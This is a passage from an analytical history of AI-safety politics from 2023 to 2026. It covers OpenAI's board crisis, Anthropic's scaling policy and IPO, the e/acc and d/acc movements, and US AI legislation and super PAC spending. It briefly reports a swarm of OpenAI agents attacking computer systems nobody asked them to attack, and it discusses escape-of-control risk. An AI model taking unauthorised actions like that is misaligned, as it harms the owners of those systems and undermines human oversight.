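Evidence that has emerged since suggests that the directors dismissed Altman because they distrusted him, not because they had seen a frightening new model, as many people guessed at the time. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust and found that worry about product safety or the pace of development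 had not caused the dismissal. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He also testified that the board had talked to Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies the weekend after the dismissal.

These accounts differ somewhat about safety, perhaps because the directors could not judge safety without information they trusted. They agree that the board never explained itself convincingly to the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price. So the worried directors had legal authority but could not use it against the employees, Microsoft and the financial interests at stake.

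The next departures came from the team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI had set it up in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic. Sutskever founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month before them, campaigned instead. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, though he expected to lose his shares as a result, and OpenAI soon stopped enforcing such promises.

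### Anthropic's case for building

Amodei makes the case in two essays from the autumn of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "middle way" between not building AI, which he argues would forfeit cures and growth or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, and building it too fast, which he argues would be reckless. He and his colleagues therefore tried to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

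Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how developers train a model, how well they understand its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also says that the race to the top works through hiring, and denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice.

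In terms of the arithmetic above, Amodei is claiming that Anthropic raises *r*, the chance that its rivals' machines turn out well. If he is right, the company does good even if it never finishes first, which is a better argument than Legg's. He writes that the method works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." His argument therefore depends on whether the benefit of raising *r* outweighs the harm of speeding up Anthropic's rivals.

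Defenders and critics of the worried founders can both cite an episode from 2022. That summer Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one in November by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic lost a head start, and its restraint delayed the race by a few months at most. A defender can conclude that no single company can slow the field, and a critic can add that OpenAI, which sped it up, was also founded by worried people.

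Amodei also answers those who wanted a pause earlier. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, and that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, today's models are worth studying, so extra time would now be useful. Legg made a similar point in 2008 when he said that safety work needed a concrete design. But a builder can make this argument at every stage, since researchers will always learn more from the next model than from the last.

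In September 2026 Amodei concluded that the industry must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

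Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer close to the AI safety movement, objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's reply to Yudkowsky depends on that premise, because having a careful company at the front does little good unless present methods, used with enough care, can produce a safe machine.

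### The pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

The most concrete product of this strategy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. The company set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and stricter safeguards for each. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied it would otherwise pause.

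Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that now have similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them from the largest developers. This is policy influence in the strict sense, because a document that worried people wrote for their own company became a model for law.

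Anthropic probably does not deserve all the credit for AI companies adopting safety policies. The British government asked companies for their policies before its November 2023 summit, and sixteen companies promised safety frameworks at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Still, when what Kingdon calls a policy window opened, Anthropic had a working policy to show officials.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, they will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry.

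An appendix lists two cases in which Anthropic would still delay. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier have contained the risk, and it has not yet done so itself. The list omits the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in that case, which it says it wants to prepare for.

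Karnofsky, who had moved from OpenAI's board to Anthropic and led the rewrite, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy if other developers made no similar commitments. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, traced how that escape clause changed. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky is right that the text contained an exception from the start, though Anthropic had widened it.

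Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but on balance came to support it. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, which would tempt the company to understate each new risk, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they worried that other companies would copy the retreat and not the new risk reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders judged the change more harshly and concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

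The spread of these policies had depended on the idea that a company would bind itself in advance. The laws mostly kept the duty to describe precautions, while Anthropic, which invented the policy, gave up its strictest part. Anthropic itself lists faster government action among the hopes that had failed, and says that discussion of safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level.

### The listing and the break with old allies

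Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors. The seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders support them. Each founder owns more than $20 billion in shares, and the company's 5,300 employees together own an estimated $232 billion.

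Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could combine against the trust in a fight over delaying a risky model. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with far less money at stake had prevailed over the board without any formal right to overrule it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace AI training for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of its safety, and not to yield to business or political pressure. That promise goes further than the February policy, which made most delays depend on what competitors did.

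More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The company replied that it remained true to its vision of safety and had sought to make AI companies compete on it.

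The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. They also say the company "quietly weakened" its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

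The first charge is hard to dismiss, since Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field. "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February change and explained it in public. The signers who object to Anthropic's lobbying do so for different reasons. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, in its own announcement, complained that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Other signers think that Anthropic wants too much regulation, and both groups can call its lobbying "self-serving". Some signers also have a commercial interest. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes rival open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI.

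After the split, Anthropic lost the support of part of the movement that had supplied its first employees. The AI safety movement's position also became less clear, because officials who asked what worried experts wanted could now get one answer from Anthropic and another from the protesters outside. Anthropic kept its access to officials and had begun spending on elections at a level its critics could not match.

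Yet the people who signed the statement against Anthropic did not share a remedy. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, signed because he wants nobody to build superhuman AI. Émile Torres signed after arguing for years that Soares's movement and its opponents were branches of one ideology. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the online movement to develop AI as fast as possible, also signed. The statement calls on readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power but proposes no law, and it is hard to think of one that Soares and Verdon would both support.

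## The accelerationists and their opponents, 2022 to 2026

Guillaume Verdon, the accelerationist who signed the statement against Anthropic, started his movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. In May 2022 he tweeted an introduction to "effective accelerationism". Several readers replied by asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement's name, which followers shorten to e/acc, makes fun of effective altruism, or EA.

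Verdon had trained as a theoretical physicist. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, he and a fellow poster known as bayeslord recalled that they began by talking on Twitter at three or four in the morning to perhaps twenty listeners. "We decided to troll them a bit," Verdon said of the effective altruists. He also had a more serious aim. Physics had once led him into nihilism, and he knew talented people who had become depressed about the future after reading Yudkowsky and LessWrong. He wanted a culture that would encourage them to build things.

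Bayeslord was more worried about surveillance. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom had argued that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, only very intensive policing and global governance could prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom presented the argument as conditional, but bayeslord read it as a recommendation for a global panopticon. By early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruism, was gaining political influence, and bayeslord thought a global surveillance government was becoming more plausible.

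### The argument from physics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of it. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this well, and do more of it by multiplying, while intelligence helps them find energy. Companies and states act as larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism steers resources to the most useful of them, so Jezos and bayeslord call it a form of intelligence too.

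They cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher to argue that governments should leave this process alone. In their version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation slows adaptation because officials prefer uniformity, which is easier to control. They add that nobody can gather enough information to steer something as complex as a civilisation. They conclude that slowing AI is itself the danger, because a static society will eventually lose to an adaptive one.

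The physics supports much less than this. The equation behind England's work compares a process with the same process run backwards. If a process produces entropy *S*, it is exp(*S*/*k*) times more likely than its reverse, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This explains why eggs break and do not reassemble, but it does not show which of two different futures is more likely. A forest may burn in a day or rot over a century, for example, releasing much the same energy either way, and the equation does not imply that it will burn.

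Fisher's theorem has a condition that matters more for AI. Selection improves a population when the failures die out and the rest survive. If ten companies try ten designs and the bad ones go bankrupt, variety helps. But if each design has a one per cent chance of killing everybody, ten independent trials carry a risk of nearly ten per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and every further trial adds to it.

Even if the accelerationists' physics were correct, it would not establish what people should want. Jezos and bayeslord write of following the "will of the universe", and a reader answered them with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nitrogen to the soil. This is the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complained that instead of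 answering the objection, accelerationists say it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose.

If nobody can change the pace of technology, a movement to accelerate it is as pointless as a movement to slow it down. If people can speed AI up, they can also slow it down, and they need some reason to prefer one or the other. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) makes a related complaint, that e/acc puts human dignity second to a technological imperative it treats as inevitable.

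An accelerationist can repair the argument by adding that conscious minds are valuable and that more of them would be better. Verdon seems to believe this. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defended him against the charge that he would accept an AI that killed everyone, on the grounds that he thinks a world with less consciousness has less value. But with that premise, thermodynamics adds nothing to the argument. The remaining questions are whether a race between companies would produce more conscious minds, and whether people now alive would be among them.

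Jezos and bayeslord give only a thin answer. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", much as Yudkowsky did in 1999, and they expect unconscious machines to lose out to conscious ones. No one has shown that consciousness gives a machine any competitive advantage. The commenter thought the two camps mainly disagreed about whether markets align AI by themselves. Markets constrain a company that needs customers and can go bankrupt, but they would have much less power over a machine that could take what it needed. This disagreement therefore depends on the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky over how far ahead a single system could get.

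### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and then the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reached similar conclusions from economics. He told Verdon and bayeslord that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, which turns politics into a fight over how to divide existing wealth. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) argues that economies can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says that populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so growth has to come from technology. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one.

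This is a better argument than the one from entropy, because people want longer lives and cheaper food. But the small share of the gains that inventors keep doesn't show whether an invention harms bystanders, and the dispute over AI is about a harm that might fall on everyone.

The manifesto's strongest claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, and he calls it a form of murder to prevent such an AI from existing. This charge is too broad, because an investor who funds a video game instead of a drug company also leaves a cure unmade, and Andreessen is unlikely to call that murder. Slowing AI would delay some cures, but how many depends on which AI is slowed. A rule about the largest general-purpose models need not apply to a program that reads X-rays.

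Andreessen's manifesto does not weigh the possibility of catastrophe. It mentions "existential risk" only as one of the slogans of a "mass demoralization campaign", alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics". His earlier essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, argued that AI is a program that people own and control, so it is a category error to imagine it deciding to kill them. This argument assumes that a program cannot pursue goals its owners did not intend.

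*The technology bucket error* offers a reply that does not require pessimism about technology. Someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and expect wonderful outcomes otherwise. That person can agree that technology is generally good and still think the risk far too high, because the stakes are so large and changing course would be hard. The good record of past technology includes only mistakes that people survived, since nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone.

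Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed Andreessen's description of his own creed. The manifesto contains those denials, but it also envisions a future population of 50 billion and prices close to zero. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published counterarguments. Andreessen responded by blocking him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

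### Whether the two camps ever shared a home

The evidence that e/acc shares a past with the AI safety movement is mixed. Verdon described himself as having had a "posthumanist/transhumanist bent", and he called his computer-chip company Extropic. A veteran of the extropian mailing lists wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is about "all the things we used to discuss" on those lists, including nanotechnology, uploading and space. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" and lists Ray Kurzweil among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. So both camps believe that superhuman machines are coming, which most people in 2022 did not believe.

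The other line of descent, which did not come out of the extropian list or the AI safety movement, runs through Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Drawing on French philosophy and science fiction, Land and his colleagues in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit described capitalism as an intelligence that was building itself and would eventually leave humans behind. Some of his left-wing readers later hoped to push capitalist technology past capitalism. A flurry of manifestos and anti-manifestos followed, which e-flux (2025) looks back on with some irony. Land moved to the far right and argued for replacing democracies with states run like companies.

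E/acc borrowed from Land. Jezos and bayeslord credit him in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him, though he changed its meaning. In the 2023 conversation he summarised Land as believing that the machine had enslaved mankind, but in the manifesto he wrote of it, "It serves us." Verdon is closer to Land, since he does not mind if the intelligence that spreads to the stars is no longer human.

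The founders of e/acc therefore did not break away from the AI safety movement. They describe mocking effective altruists from outside and never mention having been members. The two groups shared an audience of people in technology companies who had read Yudkowsky and wanted to know what to think about the future. The older transhumanists did split, and so did the AI companies. E/acc gave a name and a set of jokes to people on one side of an existing division.

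Some critics regard the difference as superficial. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls both movements a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses. Unchained, a cryptocurrency outlet, published the view that they are branches of one Silicon Valley ideology, which is related to the TESCREAL thesis. White's description fits Andreessen fairly well, because his firm has invested in dozens of AI companies and he argues for leaving them alone, but it fits Yudkowsky badly, because the treaty he proposes would ban the industry's most valuable product. The two movements also disagree about money. According to Mother Jones, Verdon called charity a waste and advised people to invest in start-ups. Effective altruists began with donations to the poor.

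### Positions in between

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, answered Andreessen within six weeks in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that delay does harm, since the rise in life expectancy over the past century far outweighs even the deaths from the world wars. But he denied that progress corrects its own mistakes automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar power became cheap after decades in which people worried about the climate and paid for research. He also thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours.

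Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, in four fields: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and the detection of false information. Cleaner indoor air, for example, slows any airborne virus, natural or engineered, without surveillance. d/acc thus addressed bayeslord's fear. Buterin took the idea from effective altruist writing on differential technology development, which goes back to Bostrom's 2002 proposal. He thanked reviewers from both camps, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

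Defence is hard to separate from attack. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who break into it, and Buterin admitted that some technologies fall on both sides. It is unclear whether cleaner air and better locks would protect anyone from a machine much cleverer than their designers. In 2023 Buterin had felt "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing technology, but by January 2025 he had accepted that defence might not be enough. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed holding users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that failed, he wanted governments to be able to impose a "soft pause" through controls built into industrial computing hardware. The pause could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik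 published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025).

D/acc has attracted money from people who worry about AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, interviewed Buterin and advertised a programme for founders of defensive start-ups. The programme covered their living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

The progress movement rejected both camps, for different reasons. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped start it in 2019 with an article in *The Atlantic* that called for a science of progress, to study why some places and periods improve faster than others. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, disagrees both with optimists who assume things will turn out well and with pessimists who think problems can't be solved. He calls himself a "solutionist" and counts safety,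 including cleaner water and safer aeroplanes, among the achievements of progress. Unlike Verdon, he judges progress by what it does for human beings.

This position is easier to hold about aeroplanes than about superhuman AI, since engineers made flying safe by studying crashes. People in the progress movement have differed over AI. Cowen argued in 2023 for going ahead because nobody can predict the effects of such a large change, while Crawford has taken the risk more seriously. In *d/acc closing panel* (2024), Buterin discussed his proposal with Yudkowsky's old opponent Robin Hanson and the progress movement economist Eli Dourado.

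### Who changed sides, and what became of e/acc

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved from enthusiasm to fear. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he writes that he became a technology journalist because the data centres of the early 2000s fascinated him, and that he came "reluctantly" to his present view. He compares AI systems to creatures in a dark room that people would rather believe are a pile of clothes on a chair. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of scaremongering to win regulation in its favour. Andreessen had made much the same accusation against safety-minded companies two years earlier.

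Verdon gave up his nihilism before e/acc began, and he has moderated his views in debate. In early 2024 he argued for hours with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz found Verdon more reasonable there than on Twitter and called him "Actually Based Beff Jezos". Because Beff Jezos began as a character, it is hard to know which of his statements to hold Verdon to.

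*Forbes* had revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023 by comparing recordings of his voice. By then e/acc had fashionable supporters. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, declared their support in their Twitter biographies (Fisher 2024, *At All Costs*), and the investor Joe Lonsdale welcomed Verdon on his podcast as the antidote to "doomer movements". The movement never had much of an organisation, though it had a newsletter, some parties and many memes.

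Accelerationism's supporters had more practical ways of reaching officials. Andreessen backed Trump in 2024, partly because of President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires, and advised him on appointments after the election. Trump then made Krishnan, who had commented on Buterin's essay, a White House adviser on AI. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI.

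It is doubtful how much of this e/acc caused. Investors in AI companies had reasons to oppose regulation before Verdon began tweeting, and Andreessen was already calling for growth. Accelerationist influence is also harder to trace than that of Anthropic's safety policy, which left a text that lawmakers could copy, because accelerationists succeed when no law passes. The e/acc movement plainly made it respectable in Silicon Valley to mock worries about AI while the heads of the leading laboratories were signing warnings about extinction, but this was influence over the agenda, mostly within one industry.

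By 2026 the investors were hosting the argument on their own programmes. Andreessen's firm reissued its discussion of the manifesto on New Year's Day. In March it broadcast a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), in which the two men debated whether anyone can steer the acceleration of AI. They had common ground on open-source software and the danger of concentrated power.

That shared fear also explains why Verdon could sign a statement with Soares that November, though he still did not think that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In 2023 he and bayeslord had already objected to a few companies using safety to justify keeping control of AI, and the statement made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

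## AI legislation and election spending, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Max Tegmark, the physicist who witnessed Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, had co-founded the institute. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, but no laboratory paused.

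Some of the people most critical of the companies refused to sign. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the letter asked for too little. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, whose research the letter cited, objected that it focused on imagined future minds instead of harm that companies were already doing. These were frame disputes over both the problem and the remedy.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety avoided the dispute over remedies by proposing none. In a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were all able to sign it while competing to build the technology. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

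Officials soon adopted the description. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that he would host a summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address. The statement influenced the political agenda unusually directly, although Sunak may have needed little persuading, because he had met the heads of the three leading laboratories a week before it appeared.

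The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned a £100 million task force into a permanent institute, which still tests AI models. Two days before the summit, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any model then on sale had needed.

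President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told a follow-up summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The worried scientists had reached presidents within a year, but their success in America lasted fifteen months because the next president could cancel it with a signature. Statutes are harder to undo, and by then the people who wanted them had turned to state legislatures.

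### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included Encode Justice, a youth group, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could also have been sued if their carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

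Wiener's original, stricter text would have created a state agency to oversee developers, made them certify their plans under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue before anyone was hurt. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and in August Wiener removed the agency and the perjury penalty and confined most lawsuits to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, becoming the only leading laboratory to speak up for it. Anthropic's part in weakening the bill is one source of the later complaint that it weakens safety bills.

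Hinton, Bengio, Musk, the actors' union and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Companies that let anyone download their models feared they would be liable for what other people did with those models.

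Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It covers models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so his stated objection to the first bill doesn't explain why he accepted this one.

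After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. They recommended openness, whistleblower protection and accident reporting, and Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas. Unlike SB 1047, it has no rule about shutting models down and creates no new liability for catastrophes. Legislators also cut a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while industry associations opposed it. The final version mainly requires companies to publish and follow the kind of safety plan that the largest of them had already written.

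### New York's bill and the fight over preemption

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former software engineer, wrote the bill. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenders.

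Technology companies pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken New York's bill, and she signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines by 90 percent. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting accidents than SB 53 set and gained a small office to oversee developers, roughly the provisions Wiener had given up in California.

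| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) | RAISE Act (law, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Cut before passage | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeat offences |

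A $1 million fine would take at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, so these laws rely more on publicity and whistleblowers than on penalties. Lawmakers adopted the safety movement's idea of what a careful company does but removed nearly everything that could stop a company from going ahead.

People who wanted one national rule, or none, thought even these laws went too far. They sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and Andreessen's firm lobbied for the provision, and Amodei wrote against it in the *New York Times*.

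The AI safety movement was only a small part of the opposition to the ban. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected, along with online child-safety groups and musicians who feared AI imitations. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with many musicians, abandoned a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

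Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to pass it in the annual defence bill and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act after Trump had issued this one, so Sanders and Schneier (2026) overstated its effect when they wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that it had "neutered" the states. Supporters of preemption still needed a friendlier Congress.

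### The money on each side

Leading the Future, the network of super PACs that Andreessen's firm helped to finance, began in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote. Super PACs are political funds that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates. The network started with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them (Citation Needed, *Leading the Future*).

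Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator critical of the industry. Brown lost his seat, and the next year a major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, became law. The strategy depends on fear, since other lawmakers may avoid a subject after seeing a colleague lose his seat over it. Leading the Future wanted the same effect for AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarised its aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

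Public First launched a few months later to counter it. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the arms for their respective parties. Anthropic had given Public First's parent non-profit $40 million by November 2026, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide published by the Higher Ground Institute. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. This restricts the group less than it appears to, because using Anthropic's money to pay lobbyists can free up other donations for campaigns.

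Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs by October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, including $1 million from Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024. So the split among OpenAI's staff had grown into a contest between campaign funds, with OpenAI's president among the main donors on one side and former employees among those on the other.

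Estimates of the two sides' combined spending differ. Gage reports $72.3 million by 6 November, based on a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on another tracker, run by Molly White of Citation Needed.

White's tracker lists $37.6 million in spending by Leading the Future, almost $10 million more than Transformer's figure for the whole pro-industry side. Her overall total is only $6.7 million higher, so she must count less spending by groups that want more regulation. The trackers probably differ mostly because of which groups they include and how late a filing they count. Published figures for one candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina, range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million.

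The $250 million total in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) also includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent most of it. The $237 million total in Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) is the amount 17 funds had raised by June, of which they had spent $54 million.

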